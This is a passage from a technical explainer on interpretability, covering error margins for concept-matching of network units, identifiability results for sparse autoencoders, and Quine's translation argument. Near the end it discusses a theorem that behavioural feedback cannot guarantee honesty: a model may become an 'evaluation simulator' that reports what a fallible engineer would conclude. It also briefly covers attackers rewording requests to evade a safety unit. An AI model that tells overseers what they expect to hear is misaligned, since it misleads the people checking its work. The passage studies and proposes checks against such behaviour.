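All these margins cover only sampling error, which is the variation from drawing different samples from the same population with the same labels. Four other problems can make a match much worse than its interval suggests.

**Wrong labels.** More data will bring the score closer to the unit's agreement with the labeller, which may differ from its agreement with the concept. The perfect unit that had an IoU of 0.65 under a noisy labeller would still have 0.65 after a million messages, but with a very narrow margin of error. A small trusted sample can correct the score, as described earlier, but the interval must then also include the uncertainty in the labeller's error rates.

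**A different population.** *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) named the same neurons using two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal:

| Neuron | Best match on ADE20k | Score | Best match on Pascal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Bookcase | 0.070 | Bus | 0.048 |
| 37 | Boat | 0.043 | Boat | 0.213 |
| 47 | Pool table | 0.135 | Airplane | 0.079 |

Neuron 37 had the same name on both collections, but its score was five times as high on one as on the other. A larger sample from either collection would not have predicted the result on the other.

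If only the mix of inputs changes, a researcher who knows the unit's recall for each type of request can estimate its new recall by averaging those figures, weighting each by that type's share of requests in the new population. This fails when the new population contains a type of message that the old one lacked. If such messages make up 10% of the new population, the chatbot unit's accuracy could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.96, even if nothing else has changed. The surest remedy is to label a fresh sample. A change in the firing rate can also serve as a warning, and measuring it requires no labels. If the unit fired on 5% of the old messages and fires on 12% of the new ones, the old figures probably no longer apply.

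**Rare failures.** A unit that makes no mistakes on 10,000 random inputs could still be wrong on about 3 in 10,000, so a researcher should report an upper limit of 0.03% rather than zero. At that rate, a service with ten million messages a day would have 3,000 mistakes a day, possibly all on the same topic, such as overdoses. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find these mistakes. It is better to write inputs for the most harmful failures, test the unit on those separately, and keep checking a sample of its decisions once it is in use.

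**Inputs chosen by an adversary.** The 95% applies to inputs drawn at random, but somebody trying to evade the unit chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose a unit has a recall of 0.99 and each rewording of a request has an independent 1% chance of slipping past. Someone who tries 100 rewordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the unit, and someone who learns from each failure will do better. Increasing the sample size doesn't fix this, but a researcher can ask people, or a program, to try to fool the unit, and then report how many attempts they made, what they knew about the unit and how often they succeeded. Those figures describe only the attackers tested and don't bound how often a better one could succeed.

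### Reporting a match and its error

A report should let a reader recalculate the scores and judge whether they apply to a new use. The four counts are the most useful entry, because every threshold-based score and its margin can be calculated from them. The entries below assume that the chatbot unit performed as well on the second half of the messages as on the full set.

| Item | Example entry |
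|---|---|
| Concept | Request for medical advice, with the full specification attached |
| Population | Single English messages from adults to a general-purpose chatbot, sampled at random, one per user |
| Unit | Latent 4,127, with its SAE and layer; highest activation in the message |
| Relation | Partial overlap |
| Search | 65,536 latents in one layer, one threshold each, single units only |
| Data for choosing | 5,000 messages, also used to set the thresholds |
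| Data for measuring | 5,000 other messages, used once |
| Counts | Both 150, unit only 100, concept only 100, neither 4,650 |
| IoU | 0.43 ± 0.07 |
| Precision and recall | 0.60 ± 0.09 each |
| Type of margin | Hoeffding, 95% for each score separately |
| Labels | Who or what supplied them, their error rates on a trusted sample, and whether the scores correct for them |
| Stability of the choice | Runner-up's score, and the bootstrap share or prediction set |
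| Near misses | Results on inputs written to separate the concept from its neighbours, kept apart from the scores above |
| Interventions | What changed in the output when somebody changed the unit, or "not tested" |
| Other populations | Results on each, or "not tested" |
| Deliberate evasion | Attempts, successes and what the testers knew, or "not tested" |

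## Whether a match can be guaranteed in principle

A larger sample narrows the margin of error around a score, but even unlimited data on a model's behaviour would not determine what its parts represent, because two models can make exactly the same predictions with different internal structure.

Suppose one network has a unit h₁ that equals 1 on requests for medical advice and a unit h₂ that equals 1 on cooking questions. Each is 0 on all other inputs, and the next layer computes 3h₁ + h₂. A second network has the units u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₁ + 2h₂. Its next layer computes 5u − 2v, which also equals 3h₁ + h₂.

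| Message | h₁ | h₂ | 3h₁ + h₂ | u | v | 5u − 2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical request | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Cooking question | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody could tell from the outputs which network has a unit for medical requests. In the second network, neither unit picks out medical requests at any threshold, because both respond at least as strongly to cooking questions. The direction 2u − v picks them out, but finding it requires access to the activations.

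### Why behaviour does not fix a translation

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a similar argument about language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes Quine's best-known example. A translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past, and guesses that it means "rabbit". The translator tests the guess by pointing to other rabbits and an owl and asking "Gavagai?" each time. The speaker says yes to the rabbits and no to the owl. But these answers support "undetached rabbit part" equally well, because any visible rabbit has visible parts.

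The translator could point to the rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to rule out "rabbit part" as the translation. But the speaker's phrase for "is the same as" might really mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then the answer would be yes whether "gavagai" means "rabbit" or "rabbit part".

Quine's general version uses a proxy function, which pairs every object with a different object. Reynolds explains in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* that a translator can reinterpret each predicate to apply to the paired objects instead of the original ones, without changing the wording of any sentence. The second network above works in much the same way, because it mixes the units and a change in the next layer's weights cancels the mixing.

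The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never fully determines any theory, and that nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees or tables. Quine replied that translation has a further problem, because even a complete physical theory of the world would be compatible with more than one translation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, Quine took successful translation for granted and argued that it may be possible in more than one way, so this argument doesn't show that translation is impossible. He thought there was a trivial proof that the reference of single words is indeterminate, but he called the stronger claim that the meaning of whole sentences is indeterminate a conjecture. In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), he also left open whether a complete theory of the world could have an equally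 successful rival that no one could translate into it.

For concept matching, the choice between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" is harmless, because both are present in exactly the same inputs and a unit that matches one matches the other equally well. The choice is harmful when two concepts coincide in the available evidence but not in later inputs, as with pneumonia and hospital markings when a network is used at a new hospital.

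Quine's translator could use only the speaker's behaviour. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts this tradition with David Lewis's version of the problem, which starts from all the physical facts about a person. For a network, these facts include its weights and activations. They are much better evidence than behaviour alone, but they still leave open whether the network has anything that corresponds to a person's concept.

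### A condition under which a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a condition that guarantees a translation. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same two observable things, X₁ and X₂, equally well. Each explains the observations with hidden variables, and these may be completely different. (The paper calls hidden variables "latents", but they need not be SAE latents.)

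Their standard example is a container of gas, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two separate regions. Two properties matter:

- **Mediation:** once somebody knows the hidden variable, learning X₁ doesn't improve their predictions of X₂. Temperature has this property, because the regions have nothing else in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the hidden variable, and so is X₂ alone. Temperature has this property too, because a thermometer in either region gives the same reading.

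A natural latent is a hidden variable with both properties. The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both mediate. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If her variable is a function of Bob's, anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short:

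1. By redundancy, Alice's variable equals some function f₁(X₁) and also some function f₂(X₂).
2. Fix the value of Bob's variable. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
3. These two quantities are always equal. Independent quantities can be always equal only if they don't vary, so each value of Bob's variable allows just one value of Alice's.

For the other direction, X₁ is itself a mediator, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. The same is true of X₂ with the roles swapped, so Bob could use either one as the hidden variable. Alice's variable therefore has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means.

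The three steps use only the redundancy of Alice's variable and the mediation of Bob's. So if Alice is a person with a concept and Bob is a network, the network's hidden variables have to explain everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, but the concept doesn't.

### The coin example

Real conditions hold only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin flip, and zero bits is certainty. With two observables, their bound is

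uncertainty about Alice's variable, given Bob's ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red is the error in redundancy.

The paper illustrates the bound with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Somebody flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is the side that came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias represents Bob's variable, and the first batch's median represents Alice's. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. The second batch nearly always reveals the first batch's median, except when the coin is almost fair. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that median remain, so the bound is 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

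The paper leaves a tighter bound as an exercise. Given the bias, the second batch adds no information about the first. The uncertainty about the median is therefore the same given the bias alone as given both the bias and the second batch, and it can't exceed 0.058 bits.

For a yes-or-no quantity, an average uncertainty of H bits means that the best guess is wrong at most H/2 of the time. This turns the bounds into error rates:

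| Method | Uncertainty about the median | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| General bound | 0.12 bits | At most 6% |
| Tighter bound | 0.058 bits | At most 3% |
| Direct calculation | 0.041 bits | About 1.3% |

An error rate of 6% is good for the median, because both answers are equally likely and guessing would be wrong half the time. The same rate would be useless for a concept that appears in 5% of messages, because always answering "no" would be wrong only 5% of the time. For a rare concept, the errors in mediation and redundancy must be much smaller for the theorem's guarantee to be useful.

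### Do real models meet the conditions?

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂. A model that predicts better than people breaks this assumption. For example, the chest X-ray networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly from an image, but a doctor who ignored the metal token in the corner could not. Alice and Bob only have to agree on the two chosen observables, so a researcher could look for a pair that people and the model predict equally well. But the most interesting concepts may be the ones that help the model predict better than people.

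A researcher could avoid this problem by applying the three steps to frequencies in real data rather than to anyone's predictions. Suppose X₁ is the first half of a conversation and X₂ is the second. Redundancy means that a rater who sees only the first half would label the concept the same way as one who sees only the second. To test mediation, the researcher could train one program to predict the second half from the network's activations on the first half, and another to predict it from both those activations and the text of the first half. If the second program predicts better, the activations leave out relevant information. If it doesn't, they may still leave some out, because the program may have missed a connection between the halves.

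A model trained for a narrow task will probably fail this test because it can discard information the task doesn't need. The train-recognition networks apparently did this with open-roof cars. Mediation is more plausible for a language model trained to predict all kinds of text.

Some pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ become independent once we fix something that can be calculated from either alone. The bound also depends on how the researcher divides the data. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, treating every roll as a separate observable gives a poor bound, while comparing the first 500 with the last 500 gives a much better one.

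Even when every condition holds, the theorem doesn't guarantee a unit. X₁ counts as a mediator, so a network that merely stored the user's message would satisfy the mediation condition. "Translating" its activations into the concept would require reading the message and deciding whether it asks for medical advice, which a flexible probe could learn to do itself. In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) would count such a probe as part of the measuring instrument without separate evidence that the network uses the same interpretation. They also note that agreement with an analyst's standard may show only conformity to that standard.

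### Finding the translation without labels

The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the translation. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) study how far a search can get without paired examples. In one of their models, each language describes a network of facts, such as which animals eat which others. One could match the Welsh sentences *bwytaodd siarc siarc* and *bwytaodd siarc eog* to "sharks eat sharks" and "sharks eat salmon" from the pattern of repetition alone.

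If the source language has 9 animals and the target has 10, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them. The translator that makes the sentences most plausible has an error of at most roughly

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) × √(r log n / m)

apart from constant factors. Here n and r are the numbers of animals in the target and source languages, d is the average number of links per animal, m is the number of source sentences, and α is the degree of agreement between the two sets of facts. More sentences shrink the second term but not the first. If α halves, d has to be four times as large to keep the first term the same.

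The first term reflects ambiguities in the structure. If A eats B, B eats C and C eats A, the three animals could be rotated without changing the pattern, and more sentences about the same facts wouldn't help identify them. Labelling one animal would identify the other two, which is a good reason to combine structural matching of units with even a few labelled examples.

### When data can identify a concept

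A concept is identifiable if every model that fits unlimited data of a given kind must contain it, apart from some stated ambiguity. The main obstacle is that if two concepts always occur together, as in the X-ray case, no method can separate them without further assumptions. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) adds that, in theory, a couple of examples in which the concepts don't vary together can be enough to separate them.

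*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that comparing classes of examples can separate concepts. Suppose pictures of sharks involve "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and pictures of turtles involve "shell" and "ocean". Comparing the two classes isolates "shell". It also separates "predator" and "sleek body" from the rest, but not from each other. A third class, such as a sleek fish that eats only plankton, could separate those two. Every concept that depends on the class is identifiable if the classes differ enough, and even if they don't, any concept with a suitable comparison still is.

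The result holds for any smooth, reversible process by which concepts produce pictures, provided that the classes are known and the concepts are independent within each class. For example, "wings" and "feathers" may be related in general but independent among birds. Independence within each class seems doubtful for many everyday concepts.

Pooling data across tasks can also hide a concept. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) studies many tasks that depend on the same small group of directions. If half the tasks reward formal language and half penalise it, the average relationship between formality and reward is zero, so the direction doesn't show up in the pooled averages, though it does in the averages for each task.

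For SAEs, the uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues requires inputs that cover every combination of K features. With 16,384 features and K = 20, there are about 10⁶⁶ combinations, many of which would make no sense in a real text. Their theorem about smaller SAEs has a weaker condition. For every two features, some inputs must contain the first without the second, and others the second without the first. They adjust this condition for hierarchies, where a feature such as "dog" can't occur without "animal".

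*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery in an extreme case, where almost every input has at most one active feature. The Gemma 2 SAEs mentioned earlier are far from that case, with 13 to 23 active latents on average. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether trained SAEs meet the usual mathematical conditions for a unique answer, one of which is that no two directions are too similar.

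Controlled changes to the inputs may help guarantee a match. An SAE can be trained on the difference between a network's activations on two inputs, instead of the activations themselves. If only a few concepts change between the inputs, the difference is sparse. According to *From Isolation to Entanglement*, representations learned from these differences are provably identifiable, a property typical SAEs lack.

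Identifiability always leaves some ambiguity, and some kinds are worse than others for matching:

| Remaining ambiguity | What stays unknown | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Order and scale | Which direction on the list is which concept, and how large its values should be | *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) |
| Order and a separate transformation of each concept | The same, plus how evenly the values are spaced | Zheng and colleagues |
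| Rotation | Which directions within a group are the individual concepts | *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* |
| Any reversible linear mixture | Which directions in the whole space are the individual concepts | Earlier results that Zheng and colleagues describe |

In the first two cases, a researcher gets a list of candidates and needs labels to pick one and set a threshold. With rotation, the data might establish that two directions together represent how urgent and how severe an illness is, but any other pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane would fit equally well. The researcher then has to use labels to find the direction itself, much as with a probe.

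Language models may be close to the last case. Under the assumptions of *Concept Component Analysis* (2026), a language model's activations are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of each concept's possible values, given the text so far. A linear probe could then recover a concept's log-probability, but individual neurons need not correspond to single concepts.

### What feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee

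People could ask a model about a concept and train it to answer honestly, instead of searching for the concept inside the model. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on the answers can't guarantee that the model will answer honestly. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the model considers most likely.

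One of their examples is a model that judges whether computer code is correct, with a human engineer marking its answers. The engineer misses some subtle bugs. Two policies could earn high marks: reporting whether the code is correct, or reporting what the engineer would conclude. The second is an "evaluation simulator". The paper has a theorem for each of two situations:

- If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest possible reward is an evaluation simulator.
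- If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, both policies earn full marks. Training that is indifferent between equally capable models may then produce either.

The second theorem holds even though all the feedback was correct. Its proof constructs two goals, matching the truth and matching the evaluator, that reward the same behaviour on all the training data but different behaviour on some other data.

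The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it rules out certainty that a model is honest but not a high probability of it. It also depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. If a training method favoured simpler policies, for example, and honesty were simpler than predicting an engineer's mistakes, the theorem wouldn't apply. Training could also favour predicting the mistakes over honesty.

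The same problem affects the choice of a unit. Suppose the engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code, judging 950 correctly and approving the other 50, which contain subtle bugs. One unit tracks whether the code is correct, and another tracks how the engineer would label it.

| Labelled examples | Accuracy of the correctness unit | Accuracy of the engineer unit |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 95% | 100% |
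| Only the 950 that the engineer judged correctly | 100% | 100% |

A search using all the labels would choose the wrong unit, much as in the earlier example of a labeller that mistook symptoms for requests. Without the mistaken labels, the two units tie.

Reading a model's internals could still help. An honest model and an evaluation simulator give the same answers in training, but they may compute them differently. If a researcher could find the correctness unit, a mismatch between that unit and the model's answer would be evidence of dishonesty. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability as future work. The theorem covers only training that depends on behaviour, so it doesn't rule out such feedback.

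### Concepts that people cannot label

To find the correctness unit, a researcher needs examples that the engineer mislabels, because correctness and the engineer's opinion differ only on those. The available remedies depend on why the labels are missing or wrong.

Sometimes labels are missing because nobody has measured the fact. Friedl and colleagues describe a model that answers questions about sunshine using weather reports that list only temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine sensors at a few stations would provide labels. Better instruments can settle a question later. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 Johann Galle observed it through a telescope, about one degree from its calculated position.

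In other cases people have the data but can't interpret it. A drone's operator might receive the same laser measurements as the drone but be unable to recognise the objects in them. Somebody could go and look at the objects, or at least a sample of them.

For code, a researcher can plant bugs. Whoever inserts a bug knows it is there, even if the engineer would miss it:

| Code | Correctness unit | Engineer unit |
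|---|---|---|
| Correct | Fires | Fires |
| Obvious bug | Silent | Silent |
| Planted subtle bug | Silent | Fires |

This separates the two units without requiring the engineer to improve. But planted bugs may differ from natural ones, and a unit could track "a careful researcher would call this correct", which fits every row of the correctness column. The method therefore lets people check more cases, but it can't cover bugs that nobody would recognise or know how to plant.

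A concept's relations with other concepts provide some evidence of a match without labels. Sunshine warms the air, so changing a sunshine unit should change the model's temperature predictions. Changing a unit for "the evaluator would say it was sunny" should change the model's answer about sunshine but not its temperature predictions. But a unit for "few clouds" might also pass this test, because it has many of the same relations as sunshine.

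### What each result offers in practice

Friedl and colleagues assume that the people and the model share variables, and they leave mismatched concepts to later work. Wentworth and Lorell address that mismatch, but their theorem doesn't cover whether the model will report a shared variable honestly. Someone who wanted both guarantees would have to meet both sets of conditions.

Most of the conditions concern all possible inputs or unlimited data, so a test on a real model can show that a condition fails but not that it holds.

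| Result | Assumes | Guarantees | What a researcher can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quine's proxy functions | The translator has only behaviour to go on | More than one translation fits | Whether outputs stay the same after mixing a layer's units and adjusting the next layer |
| Wentworth and Lorell | Shared predictions, a concept that either observable reveals, and hidden variables that explain everything the observables have in common | The concept is a function of the hidden variables taken together | Whether raters who see different parts agree, and whether the original text improves on predictions from the activations |
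| Peng and colleagues | Activations are sums of a few directions, and the inputs combine them in enough ways | Any efficient description uses the same directions | Whether SAEs of different sizes, or trained on different data, share directions |
| Zheng and colleagues | Known classes that differ enough, and a reversible process | Each concept that depends on the class, apart from order and a separate transformation | Whether the chosen classes differ in the concept |
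| Friedl and colleagues, second theorem | Training is indifferent between equally capable models, and the evaluator errs only outside the training data | Training may produce an evaluation simulator | How the model answers on planted cases that the evaluator would misjudge |
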